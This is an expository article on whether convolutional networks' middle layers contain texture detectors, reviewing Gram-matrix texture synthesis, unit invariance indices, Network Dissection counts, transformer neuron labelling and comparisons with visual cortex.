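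This explains why matching one early layer gives poor textures. Swapping the two edges turns off a corner unit like the one worked out earlier, but it doesn't change the Gram matrix of the edge layer. It does change the Gram matrix of the next layer, where the corner unit is itself a channel. Each layer thus turns some arrangements of parts into the activity of a single channel, and summing over positions preserves that activity. When Gatys and colleagues applied the method to an ordinary photograph, the result kept small pieces of the scene intact but scattered them, and matching more layers made the pieces larger.

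At the top of VGG-19, the Gram matrix loses almost none of the information the network uses to classify images. A simple classifier that used only the matrix of the last pooling layer had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 88.6 per cent for the full network. Channels at that depth may respond to eyes or wheels, and the matrix discards only their positions, so this result doesn't show that texture in the everyday sense identifies nearly all of ImageNet. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) reports a related finding in VGG-16, where leaving the strongest responses out of the Gram matrix removed much of the structure from the synthesised images.

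The sum in a Gram matrix discards position no matter what the channels respond to, so it can produce a texture description from any layer. It therefore can't be used to identify which units are texture detectors, and it gives little reason to single out the middle layers. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* used Gram matrices from five layers in each of 12 networks to sort 5,640 texture photographs into 47 groups, then compared the groups with 47 categories based on people's descriptions, such as "striped" and "woven". For most networks, the agreement kept rising with depth and was highest in the last layer tested. Even there it reached only about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits.

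### Convincing textures from random filters

In 2015, Gatys and colleagues also tried their method on a network with VGG-19's architecture but random weights. The method failed, and they concluded that the learned filters were crucial. But in 2016, Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel, Gatys and colleagues got convincing textures from a single convolutional layer of random filters (*Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*).

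Their best version used 128 random filters at each of eight widths, from 3 to 55 pixels. Its textures often rivalled those from the trained VGG-19 and sometimes looked better, especially for regular patterns such as brick walls. In versions where every filter was 11 pixels wide, random filters did at least as well as filters derived from photographs. The researchers suspect that the optimisation in 2015 stopped too early, and they multiplied the error by ten million to keep theirs going.

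One weakness is that the random-filter textures vary less from one sample to the next. With 1,024 channels, the Gram matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, and quite possibly only the original image matches all of them. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues mention anecdotal cases in which deeper random networks reproduced the original exactly, so part of the quality may come from copying. But copying doesn't explain why, when they compared patches from ten textures, the random filters separated patches of different textures about as well as VGG-19 did.

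Gatys and colleagues synthesized good textures with VGG-19, whose filters were not trained to detect textures. Their results show that averages over many filters contain enough information to describe a texture. Synthesis can succeed without any single unit responding to texture as such, so these results are not evidence that the network's middle layers contain texture detectors.

### Six images for one unit

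Cadena and colleagues tested individual units instead. Their starting point was a weakness of activation maximisation that stripes illustrate well. Let $\varphi$ be the phase of a striped pattern, meaning how far the stripes have shifted. One striped filter responds to the pattern with $\cos\varphi$, and a second filter, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, with $\sin\varphi$. A unit that adds the squares of the two gives

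$$\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi=1$$

at every phase, so it is perfectly phase-invariant. A more realistic unit adds up several filters with slightly uneven weights. Its activation stays above 80 per cent of the maximum at every phase but is highest at one. When Cadena and colleagues ran ordinary activation maximisation on such a unit, four of the six runs found that same peak. Anyone looking at the pictures would think that the unit needs its stripes in one exact position.

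To find the whole range of images that activate a unit, the researchers optimised six images together, with the objective

$$\sum_{i} a(x_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{i}\log P(x_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term adds up the unit's activations. The second, which has a small weight of $\alpha=0.0005$, favours images to which a separate model of natural images assigns high probability. The third rewards variety within the batch. The distance $d$ compares the activations that two images produce in the preceding layer, so it measures the differences that the network's filters detect. Each image is exactly as large as the unit's receptive field, which prevents the tiling that affects pictures of whole channels.

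The third term uses the smallest distance between any two images because a large average distance does not guarantee a good spread. Suppose the six images are striped patterns with evenly spaced phases, 60 degrees apart. The average distance between two of them is 108 degrees. If three images instead share one phase and the other three share the opposite phase, the average is still 108 degrees, although the batch contains only two different images. The smallest distance is 60 degrees in the first batch and 0 in the second, so maximising it produces the even spread.

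The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between variety and activation. Cadena and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, each double the last, and for each unit kept the largest one that left the average activation of the batch above 90 per cent of the maximum. They chose the 90 per cent threshold by eye. Because it applies to the average, a single image can fall below it.

Across the six images for the grid unit in conv3_1 of VGG-19, the grid's position and angle and the background colour vary, but the spacing of the lines hardly changes. In the images for the circle unit in the same layer, the circle varies in size and colours but stays in the same place.

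### Two indices

Cadena and colleagues then turned the contrast between grid and circle into two numbers. For the *shift invariance index*, they synthesised an image twice as wide as the receptive field, adjusting it to raise the unit's average activation over all the crops that fit inside it. They divided this average by the average for the six images:

$$S=\frac{\text{average activation over all crops of the large image}}{\text{average activation over the six images}}$$

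For a grid unit, the large image can be one continuous grid, so every crop contains grid and $S$ is close to 1. A circle unit needs its circle in one part of the receptive field, and most crops have it in the wrong place or cut it off, so $S$ is low. A corner unit also scores low, even though its whole-channel picture may look like checked cloth. On the canvas of small bright squares described earlier, the toy corner detector is fully active at 784 of 50,176 positions, which gives an average of less than 0.02, compared with 1 for a single well-placed corner.

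The *linear combination index* measures a different kind of tolerance. Six images make 15 pairs. The researchers averaged the two images of each pair pixel by pixel, restored the contrast, and recorded the activation:

$$C=\frac{\text{average activation over the 15 blended images}}{\text{average activation over the six images}}$$

Blending two grids that differ in position and angle produces a tangle of fainter lines with the wrong spacing. The activation drops, so $C$ is low for a grid unit. A corner is more robust. Suppose a unit responds to a top-left corner and lets each of its two edges shift a little. Near an edge, the brightness follows a wave, and the sum of two waves with the same wavelength is another such wave, halfway between them:

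$$\cos x+\cos(x+\delta)=2\cos\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\cos\!\big(x+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\big)$$

The blended image therefore still contains a corner, with its edges between the two original positions, and the unit still responds. (The waves cancel if they are exactly half a cycle apart, but smaller shifts only reduce the contrast, which the researchers restore.) Blends of circles with slightly different outlines still activate the circle unit for the same reason.

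| What the unit responds to | Shift invariance index | Linear combination index |
|---|---|---|
| A grid in any position and at any angle | High | Low |
| A circle or corner in one place, with some tolerance | Low | High |
| Stripes at one angle, in any position | High | High |
| One exact image | Low | High |

The third row shows that the indices are not opposites by definition. Shifted stripes at the same angle blend into stripes again, so a unit of this kind passes both tests. The fourth row follows from the formula, because blending six nearly identical images changes almost nothing. A high linear combination index is therefore evidence of tolerance only if the six images differ substantially.

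### VGG-19 and ResNet-50 compared

In VGG-19, the grid and circle units are the two ends of a continuous range. Across the layers from conv2_1 to conv3_4, units with a high shift invariance index tended to have a low linear combination index, most clearly in the conv3 layers. The definitions of the indices don't force this pattern, since a unit could in principle score high on both. Cadena and colleagues did not set a cut-off above which a unit counts as a texture detector, so they don't report what percentage of units in each layer are texture detectors.

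Training accounts for much of the invariance. Cadena and colleagues repeated the six-image search on a network with the same filter sizes and pooling steps but random weights. All 256 units in the trained conv3_1 were more invariant than those in the random network. For the trained units, the variety term increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100, while reducing activation by no more than a tenth. The researchers report in their supplement that trained units were also more invariant in every other layer they studied. Random filters are enough to describe a texture, as the synthesis experiments showed, but they don't produce units like the grid detector.

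Two of the results fit poorly with the standard sequence. First, higher layers tended to be less shift-invariant than lower ones, for example within the conv3 group. If texture detectors replaced edge detectors as depth increased, one would expect shift invariance to increase too, at least up to some point. The measurements stop at conv3_4, the eighth of VGG-19's sixteen convolutional layers, so they don't show whether the decline continues.

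The second is that ResNet-50 had almost no phase-invariant units. Cadena and colleagues examined its early layers up to conv3_1, the fourth block, where the receptive fields are about as large as in the VGG-19 layers they had studied. When they synthesised large images for these units, the crops looked largely different from the images that activated the units most, but blended pairs still produced high activations. By these measures, the early units of ResNet-50 lie almost entirely towards the shape end of the range.

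Both networks were trained on ImageNet and classify it with comparable accuracy, so not every network needs texture detectors at this depth to recognise photographs. It is safer to say that some units in the early and middle layers of VGG-19 detect textures, because "middle layers detect textures" is too general. These units pass a much harder test than looking like mesh in a gallery, but the test still relies on synthetic images and near-maximum activations.

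ResNet-50 may have texture detectors in its later layers, which Cadena and colleagues did not examine. It could also represent textures without such detectors, because a weighted sum over many units can identify a texture even if each unit depends on position. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a simple classifier could identify an image's texture with 80.9 per cent accuracy from ResNet-50's activations just before the final pooling. That layer is far deeper than the ones Cadena and colleagues examined, but the result shows that having few texture units in the earlier layers doesn't prevent the network from representing texture.

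### A rival explanation, and newer networks

Style transfer repaints one image in the style of another by matching Gram matrices. It works much better with VGG-19 than with ResNet-50, and Cadena and colleagues suggested that the difference between the networks might explain why. ResNet-50 may lack the texture units that the method needs.

Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, give a more convincing explanation based on ResNet-50's skip connections. The input that a skip connection carries past a block is never negative, so an activation that is already large tends to stay large or grow. In the deeper layers, a few channels then dominate the Gram matrix, and the optimisation copies their patterns and neglects the rest. When Wang and colleagues removed the skip connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights, the results improved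 drastically. Adding skip connections to a VGG-like network ruined its results.

They also improved the results without changing the network, by evening out the activations before computing the Gram matrix. Crowdworkers preferred the evened-out version of a trained ResNet-50 to the standard one in 83 per cent of choices, and to the standard VGG-19 in 67 per cent. The gain was about as large for a ResNet-50 with random weights, at 84 per cent. A network with random weights has no learned texture units, so their absence can't be the main reason for the poor results. This undermines Cadena and colleagues' explanation of the puzzle, but not their measurements of the units.

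Those measurements need repeating, since they cover only the early and middle layers of two networks. Nobody seems to have published the two indices for a newer network. Neuroscientists also continue to study invariance. Ding, Tran and colleagues, including Cadena and Ecker, studied it in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026).

The closest recent work on artificial networks is *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), which searches for images that keep a unit's activation near a reference level while changing the activations in some earlier layer as much as possible. Most of the experiments concern output units in ResNet-50, such as the one for "cup". Changing the pixels as much as possible mainly altered brightness and contrast. Changing a middle layer's activations altered mostly texture and colour,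 and changing a late layer's activations altered the viewpoint or the number of objects.

The middle layer in that experiment is deeper than any ResNet-50 layer that Cadena and colleagues tested, so ResNet-50 may well represent texture there. But the experiment concerns the layer as a whole and doesn't identify any unit as a texture detector. Tausani and colleagues call their descriptions of the images approximate. Their standard of invariance is also looser. In the pixel experiment on a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, activations fell by 34 per cent on average, while Cadena and colleagues allowed a fall of 10 per cent. Still, Tausani and colleagues applied their method to some units in the middle layers, so it is a reasonable starting point for a replication.

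*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) also gives some indirect support for the trade-off between texture and shape. Using a different method, it compared whole networks and found that those with more neurons representing shape had fewer representing texture. Oliveira and colleagues interpret this as competition between the two kinds of feature.

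A unit that responds to texture can also help the network recognise shapes. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) describes a channel in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer with the label "spiralled", a texture category. The researchers switched it off and showed the network images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a clock with the texture of a bicycle. The network changed its answer on some images it had classified by texture and some it had classified by shape.

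## Sorting and counting units layer by layer

To find out whether texture detectors are most common in the middle layers, researchers have to sort every channel in every layer by the same rule, including those with dull or confusing pictures, rather than rely on a handful of well-studied ones. They have done this by hand for the first five layers of InceptionV1, and with the help of labelling programs for AlexNet and several newer networks.

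### Sorting InceptionV1 by hand

In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues sorted the 1,056 channels in InceptionV1's first five layers into families, which are groups of channels that seem to detect the same thing in different orientations or colours. For each channel, the team considered the feature visualisation, the dataset examples, and the weights from the previous layer and to the next. Including the weights makes this sorting more reliable than one based on pictures alone.

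| Layer | Channels | Main families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters and colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Gabor-like filters that tolerate small shifts, colour contrasts, coarse patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines, colour contrasts, several kinds of texture, tiny curves, corners |
| mixed3a | 256 | High-low frequency detectors, curves, small circles, triangles, early fur, black-and-white detectors |
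| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, complex curved shapes, parted fur, early heads, colour spots |

The first layer is the simplest. About 85 per cent of its channels belong to two families, line and colour-contrast detectors, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a newsletter article about the work. Line detectors make up about a quarter of conv2d2, or roughly 48 channels. By mixed3b there are more than a dozen families, and even the well-known ones are small. The ten curve detectors make up 2 per cent of mixed3b, and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors make up 6 per cent of mixed3a.

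Corner and texture detectors both first appear in conv2d2. Texture and colour detectors start to make up a major part of that layer, while corner detectors are one of several small groups of simple shape detectors. The sorting therefore does not support a separate "corner stage" before textures.

Later layers also keep many of the simpler families. Mixed3b has crude detectors for very small heads, but it also has channels that respond to a spot of one colour surrounded by another, much like units two layers earlier. Colour detectors tend to persist in a different form. Before mixed3a they mostly compare a colour with its near opposite, such as blue with yellow, and from mixed3a onwards they often compare a colour with the absence of colour.

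The network's design may also favour textures in these layers. Some channels in mixed3a and mixed3b take the largest value of each input channel within a small neighbourhood and then apply a 1×1 filter. This discards the position of each value within the neighbourhood, so these channels can pass on a corner that an earlier layer detected but can't build a new one out of edges.

Olah and his colleagues describe the families as ad hoc. They suspect some are real, but say many others are categories of convenience or ones they have little confidence in. They compare their sorting to Mendeleev's sorting of the chemical elements, which was useful before anyone had a theory to explain it.

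That warning matters more for the size of a family than for the layer where it first appears. Counting high-low frequency detectors as texture detectors rather than edge detectors raises the texture share of mixed3a by 6 percentage points. Channels that respond to hatching could likewise count as textures or as groups of lines. The sorting also ends at mixed3b, so it can't show whether texture detectors become rarer in later layers.

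### Matching channels to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human sorter with a program and a fixed list of labels. They combined several image collections into one dataset, Broden, with 1,197 labels, including 584 kinds of object, 47 textures and 11 colours. People had outlined most of the objects, parts and materials, and a program had named the colour of every pixel. Texture labels such as "striped" apply to whole images.

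For each channel $k$, the program first finds a threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of the channel's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and marks the area where the activation is above the threshold. Call this area $M_k$, and call the area with label $c$ in the same image $L_c$. The score is the overlap of the two areas divided by the area they cover together, with both totals taken over many images:

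$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum |M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k\cup L_c|}$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". The sums include only images that have a label of the same type, so the program scores "striped" only on images with texture labels. A channel whose best score is above 0.04 counts as a detector for the label with that score.

For textures, 0.04 is a lenient cut-off. Suppose the 47 textures cover equal areas and a channel is active over 0.5 per cent of the texture images. If a fifth of its active area falls on striped images, its score for "striped" is

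$$\frac{0.2\times 0.005}{0.005+\tfrac{1}{47}-0.2\times 0.005}\approx 0.04$$

This is about ten times the overlap expected by chance, so the channel is somewhat selective for stripes. But four-fifths of its active area lies on other textures, and it stays below its threshold on 95 per cent of the striped area.

The same cut-off can be impossible to reach for common colours. Every pixel has a colour label, so the program scores colours on the whole dataset, where each channel is active over about 0.5 per cent of the area. If a colour covers more than an eighth of the dataset, even a channel that responds only to that colour scores less than 0.005 ÷ 0.125 = 0.04. The rule is therefore stricter for a common colour than for a texture, so it is risky to compare the numbers of colour and texture detectors.

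Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the networks in the same order. This supports comparisons between networks, but not necessarily comparisons between types of label within one layer.

### The counts for AlexNet

The most useful layer-by-layer figures come from a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). The figures are for an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. This network has the same design as the AlexNet that won the ImageNet competition, but it learned to recognise places instead of objects.

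These figures are based on human descriptions, not the 0.04 cut-off. The descriptions were collected for an earlier study, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). Three people looked at the image patches that activated a channel most, and each wrote a short phrase and a confidence score. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if all three disagreed. A channel counted as interpretable if other people then judged the phrase valid.

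The table gives the number of interpretable channels of the three largest types, and the percentage of all the channels in the layer that each type makes up. The remaining channels detect materials, parts of objects or scenes.

| Layer | All channels | Texture | Colour | Object | No accepted description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 19 (20%) | 36 (38%) | 2 (2%) | 39 (41%) |
| conv2 | 256 | 53 (21%) | 45 (18%) | 22 (9%) | 130 (51%) |
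| conv3 | 384 | 64 (17%) | 44 (11%) | 109 (28%) | 137 (36%) |
| conv4 | 384 | 72 (19%) | 19 (5%) | 127 (33%) | 126 (33%) |
| conv5 | 256 | 23 (9%) | 12 (5%) | 114 (45%) | 62 (24%) |

Colour detectors become rarer with depth and object detectors become more common, as the standard description predicts. The share of texture detectors stays between 17 and 21 per cent from conv1 to conv4 and then drops to 9 per cent, rather than peaking in the middle. In conv3 and conv4, object detectors outnumber texture detectors by well over three to two.

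Which layer ranks highest for texture detectors depends on how they are counted. Conv4 has the most, with 72, but it also has four times as many channels as conv1. As a share of interpretable channels, texture detectors peak clearly in conv2, at 42 per cent, and fall to 12 per cent in conv5.

The channel types, such as texture, are also those of the Broden labels, but the paper does not make clear whether a channel's type comes from the human phrase or from the program's label. The two "object" channels in conv1 suggest that it comes from the program's label, because a conv1 filter in AlexNet is only 11 pixels wide, too small to take in most objects, and raters rejected the program's labels for both channels.

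If the types do come from the program, a rough correction is possible. The researchers showed a new group of raters fifteen images for each interpretable channel, with a phrase from either a person or the program, and asked whether the phrase described most of the highlighted patches. For texture channels, the program's labels received 26 per cent of the votes in conv1, then 58, 42, 54 and 39 per cent in the next four layers. Multiplying each texture share by its approval rate gives 5, 12, 7, 10 and 4 per cent. On these figures, textures are more common in the three middle layers than in the first or last.

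The correction is crude because it removes channels that the program mislabeled as textures but can't add texture channels that it labeled as something else. Still, it shows that the flat trend in the table is weak evidence against a peak in the middle layers, because the first layer's "texture" labels are the least trustworthy.

The contents of the last layer depend heavily on the training task. In a network trained on places, 151 of the 256 channels in pool5 (the pooled output of conv5) were object detectors, according to lecture slides from Georgia Tech. A network trained on ImageNet had only 59. Zhou, Bau and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise scenes produces more object detectors because scenes are made up of objects.

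They also examined networks trained without human labels, for instance to reorder shuffled pieces of a photograph. Nearly all used AlexNet or a similar network, yet their conv5 had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. So a network with the depth and receptive fields of AlexNet does not necessarily progress from textures to objects. It seems to do so when recognising objects helps with the training task.

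### Labels that are not on the list

Broden has no label for edges or corners, so a channel that detects them either gets no label or gets the label of something that contains many of them.

The problem is clearest in the first layer. On a results page that MIT CSAIL published for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, only 13 of the 96 channels in conv1 pass the 0.04 cut-off. Five are labelled "veined", one "frilly", six as colours and one "sky". Most first-layer filters in networks like this detect edges, fine stripes or colour contrasts, so the "veined" filters probably respond to thin lines. Another channel's best label is "white", with a score of 0.03. It may be a poor detector, or it may be a good detector of a colour too common to pass the cut-off.

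Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the available colour and texture labels suit only a minority of channels in the lowest layer. Raters approved of the program's labels 37 per cent of the time in conv1 and 71 per cent in conv5. They approved of the human phrases 82 per cent of the time in conv1 and 91 per cent in conv5, so most of the difference comes from the program and its labels, not from channels nobody could describe.

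The cut-off also excludes many channels that people can describe. An MIT CSAIL page for an AlexNet trained on places lists 101 of 384 channels in conv3 as detectors, covering 38 labels. A similar MIT CSAIL page lists 99 of 256 channels in conv5, covering 61 labels, with at least six channels labelled "tree". In the human evaluation, people accepted descriptions for 247 channels in conv3 and 194 in conv5. The networks may not be identical copies, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

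Labels from people and from the program sometimes differ on whether a channel detects a texture. For one channel in conv4, people wrote "windows" and the program's label was "chequered". For another, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the program's label was "crosswalk". The first channel counts as an object detector under the human label but a texture detector under the program's, and the second could change from texture to object.

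Since texture labels cover whole images, the program can't check whether a channel responds to the pattern or only to certain points in it. In an image of chequered cloth, a corner detector that is active at the crossings and a true chequered-pattern detector both have all their activity inside the "chequered" area. The method can therefore confuse the two kinds of unit that Cadena and colleagues' invariance indices separate.

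Olah and his colleagues found similar mistakes when they compared their families with Network Dissection's labels for InceptionV1. Many channels in mixed3b that seemed to detect curves, boundaries or eyes weakly matched other things, often objects that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. The best match for channel 372 was a cat, but the channel seems to detect whiskers that point left. The label is understandable because whiskers are good evidence of a cat. But counting the channel as an object detector makes object detectors seem to appear in earlier layers than they do, and some of the 109 object channels in AlexNet's conv3 may be mislabeled in the same way.

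### Rotating a layer

All these counts are of single channels, which makes sense only if single channels are more meaningful than random combinations of channels. An earlier study had reported that single units in the high layers were no more interpretable than random combinations, so Bau and colleagues tested this on conv5 of the AlexNet trained on Places205.

At each position, conv5 produces a list of 256 activations, $f(x)$. The researchers multiplied it by a random rotation matrix $Q$, which replaces every activation with a weighted mixture of all 256 and loses nothing. Two channels are enough to see how this works. Let $a$ be the activation of a mesh detector and $b$ that of a dog detector. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

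$$r_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad r_2=\frac{b-a}{\sqrt2}$$

Neither mixture responds only to mesh, but $(r_1-r_2)/\sqrt2$ recovers $a$ exactly. If $g$ is the rest of the network, feeding it $Q^{\mathsf T}Qf(x)$ gives the same outputs as before.

After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. Ten repetitions each on AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a related collection with 365 kinds of scene, also produced clear drops. Training therefore tends to line concepts up with single channels rather than spread meaningful directions evenly through the layer.

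The rotation barely harmed the network's ability to learn. The researchers froze the convolutional layers of a places network and retrained the layers above them. Accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 per cent with the original channels and to 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones.

Texture information survives too, at least in the form that Gatys and colleagues use. If $G$ is the Gram matrix of the original layer, the Gram matrix of the rotated layer is

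$$G'=Q\,G\,Q^{\mathsf T}$$

The rotation leaves the distance between the Gram matrices of any two images unchanged. A layer could therefore lose most of its texture detectors under the rotation and still describe textures just as well. The number of texture detectors in a layer measures how closely textures align with individual channels, not how much texture information the layer contains. The early layers of ResNet-50 may be a real example, since Cadena and colleagues found hardly any phase-invariant units in them.

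Training methods can also change the alignment. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, considerably reduced the number of distinct detectors in AlexNet's conv5, while accuracy was 50.5 per cent with it and about 50 per cent without. Zhou, Bau and colleagues suspect that the technique lets the network rotate its channels more freely as it learns.

The published rotation tests cover only conv5, where most of the interpretable channels detect objects. It is unknown whether texture detection in conv2 to conv4 depends as much on the particular channels. MIT CSAIL's *Network Dissection* project page describes the interpretable units found so far as "just a hint" that deep networks may not be completely opaque.

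### Counts from vision transformers and ResNet-50

Vision transformers are a good test of the standard sequence because their receptive fields don't require it. Each layer can combine information from the whole image, so in principle the first layer could detect objects.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled the neurons in every layer of four vision transformers, each with twelve layers of 768 neurons, and in five layers of ResNet-50. They used CLIP-Dissect, a program that needs no outlined regions. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to rate how well a word fits an image. For neuron $k$, let $B_k$ be the set of images that activate it most. The score of word $c$ is

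$$\log E\big[p(c\mid B_k)\big]-\lambda\log p(c)$$

The first term is high if the word fits those images, and the second lowers the score of words that fit almost anything. The program chose from the 20,000 most common English words, using 113,305 images. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the neurons whose scores were above the average for their layer. Chatbots then sorted the remaining 1,450 words into categories, and people corrected the results.

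In ResNet-50, colours dominated the early layers, textures and materials the middle, and objects and other specific things the late layers. This matches the standard sequence more clearly than the AlexNet table does. The four transformers followed broadly the same sequence, although ResNet-50 had more textures in its middle layers and the transformers had more objects and natural things. Labels also repeated more often in the transformers' early layers. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 neurons were labelled "green", while most labels in late layers appeared only once or twice.

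MAE, which learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images, had the most texture neurons of the transformers. Textures and materials made up almost half of its labelled neurons in the middle layers. The AlexNets that learned without labels also had many texture detectors, so the training task seems to matter in both kinds of network. When the researchers retrained three of the transformers to recognise blood cells under a microscope, the shares of colour and texture neurons rose and the share of neurons for natural things fell.

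These percentages are shares of the neurons with the clearest labels, about 320 of 768 in each transformer layer. The cut-off is each layer's own average, so roughly the same number of neurons passes in every layer, even if one layer is much harder to interpret than another. None of the nine categories covers edges or shapes, so this study can't show where corners appear either.

The individual labels are not very stable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested CLIP-Dissect on three networks by repeatedly resampling the images it uses. On average, a neuron's most common label came up in only 51 to 67 per cent of the runs, and covering 90 per cent of the runs took three to six labels. The published averages don't distinguish switches like "dotted" to "tiles", which may have little effect on the category shares, from switches like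 "woven" to "furniture", which would matter more.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, researchers labelled sparse-autoencoder features, rather than neurons, by hand. They described 200 features per layer in three transformers, about 6,600 in all, and cross-checked one another's descriptions. Colours and lines were most common in the early layers, and parts of objects and whole objects became more common later.

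One feature in the transformer's first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside one of the square patches into which the transformer divides the image. A single patch is large enough to hold a corner, so a transformer can detect one in its first layer. Convolutional networks probably detect corners later more because their filters are small than because corners are a more advanced feature.

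In a blind test, the researchers and 16 non-experts also rated how interpretable the features and neurons were. Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle. Some middle-layer features responded to things that are hard to recognise and harder to name, such as vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. If the same is true of the transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues studied, the texture peak they found is in the layers where single-word labels work least well.

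### The sequence without a count

Some papers still report the sequence without counting anything. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, which studies a small network trained on eye scans, bases its version on looking at sixteen feature maps from each of eight convolutional layers. It describes edges and textures in the first four layers and increasingly localised and sparse responses in the later ones.

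The network has 960 channels in these layers, so the 128 maps show 13 per cent of them. The maps cover half the channels in each of the first two layers but only a sixteenth in each of the last two. If a family made up 5 per cent of the channels in one of the largest layers, a random choice of sixteen channels would miss it about 44 per cent of the time.

A feature map shows where a channel responded on a particular scan, not what pattern it responds to. The maps also get coarser with depth, from 224 × 224 values in the first two layers to 28 × 28 in the last two, where each value corresponds to a square of the scan 8 pixels wide. So a channel in the last two layers that detected fine texture would still produce a map of coarse blobs.

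## Comparing the sequence with visual cortex and theories of feature hierarchies

The usual explanation for the sequence is that a network builds complicated patterns out of simpler ones. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning in *Nature*, describe images as hierarchies in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts, and parts form objects. In their account, a convolutional layer detects combinations of features from the layer before it, and pooling merges versions of the same combination whose pieces are in slightly different positions.

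This hierarchy has no separate level for textures. A motif is a particular arrangement of edges that can vary a little in position. That describes a corner well but not a mesh, which stays the same however far it shifts. The theory can accommodate a mesh detector as a unit that adds up many copies of one motif, but it doesn't require objects to be made from such units. It therefore gives a reason to expect corners before object parts, but not a texture stage in between.

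If corner units combine the outputs of edge units, a corner unit should have large weights from different edge channels at different positions, and rearranging those weights should change the shape it detects. Its receptive field should be big enough to contain all the edges it combines, and it should come at least one layer after the units that detect them.

A simpler explanation is that receptive fields grow with depth, so deeper units can respond to larger patterns, while pooling makes responses less sensitive to exact position. If this explains most of the sequence, a similar sequence should appear whatever the network learns, and perhaps even with untrained filters.

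### Simple and complex cells

The compositional theory is appealing partly because the brain seems to work in a similar way. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two kinds of neuron in the primary visual cortex, or V1. Mély and Serre review these findings in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*. A simple cell responds best to a bar or edge at one orientation and one position, and it distinguishes a light bar on a dark background from the reverse. In monkeys, its receptive field is at most about one degree of visual angle across. A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but its receptive field is about twice as large, and it still responds when the bar or edge shifts slightly or its contrast is reversed.

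Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell pools several simple cells that share an orientation but differ slightly in position. Conv2d1 in InceptionV1 does something similar when it adds Gabor filters of opposite sign. Along the pathway from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, neurons respond to increasingly complicated patterns and tolerate larger changes in position and size, and their receptive fields grow to several degrees.

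The likeness to V1 is weak evidence that later layers build shapes out of edges. LeCun and colleagues point out that the ideas of simple and complex cells directly inspired convolutional and pooling layers, so the alternation between them is a design choice. The network does learn its edge filters, but methods with a single layer, such as sparse coding, learn very similar ones from photographs.

### Angles and textures in V2

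V2 is a better test because the designers of convolutional networks did not model their filters on its responses. Ito and Komatsu (2004), in *Representation of Angles Embedded within Contour Stimuli in Area V2 of Macaque Monkeys*, recorded from 114 neurons while two monkeys fixated on a point. Each stimulus was two lines that met at the centre of the neuron's receptive field and extended beyond its border. Each line could point in any of 12 directions, which gives 66 pairs, of which 60 are angles and 6 are straight lines.

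*Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, 2007) reports that about 80 per cent of the neurons responded to particular angles. But the response to an angle depended heavily on the responses to its two lines, and was often close to their sum. Some neurons needed only one line in the right direction. Another 29 had a narrow preference for a single angle. No neuron seemed to respond to an angle of a certain width regardless of which way it faced.

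A slight change to the toy corner unit described earlier reproduces both the additive and the narrow responses:

$$\max(0,\;h_A+v_B-\theta)$$

With $\theta=0$, the unit's response is 1 to one line and 2 to the full angle. With $\theta=1.2$, as in the original unit, it responds only to the full angle. Neurons that add up lines and neurons that respond only to an angle could therefore have the same inputs and differ only in their threshold. This is the kind of wiring the compositional theory predicts. It also suggests that "corner detector" is too precise a name for many V2 neurons, as it is for the angle units in InceptionV1 that later layers use as edge detectors.

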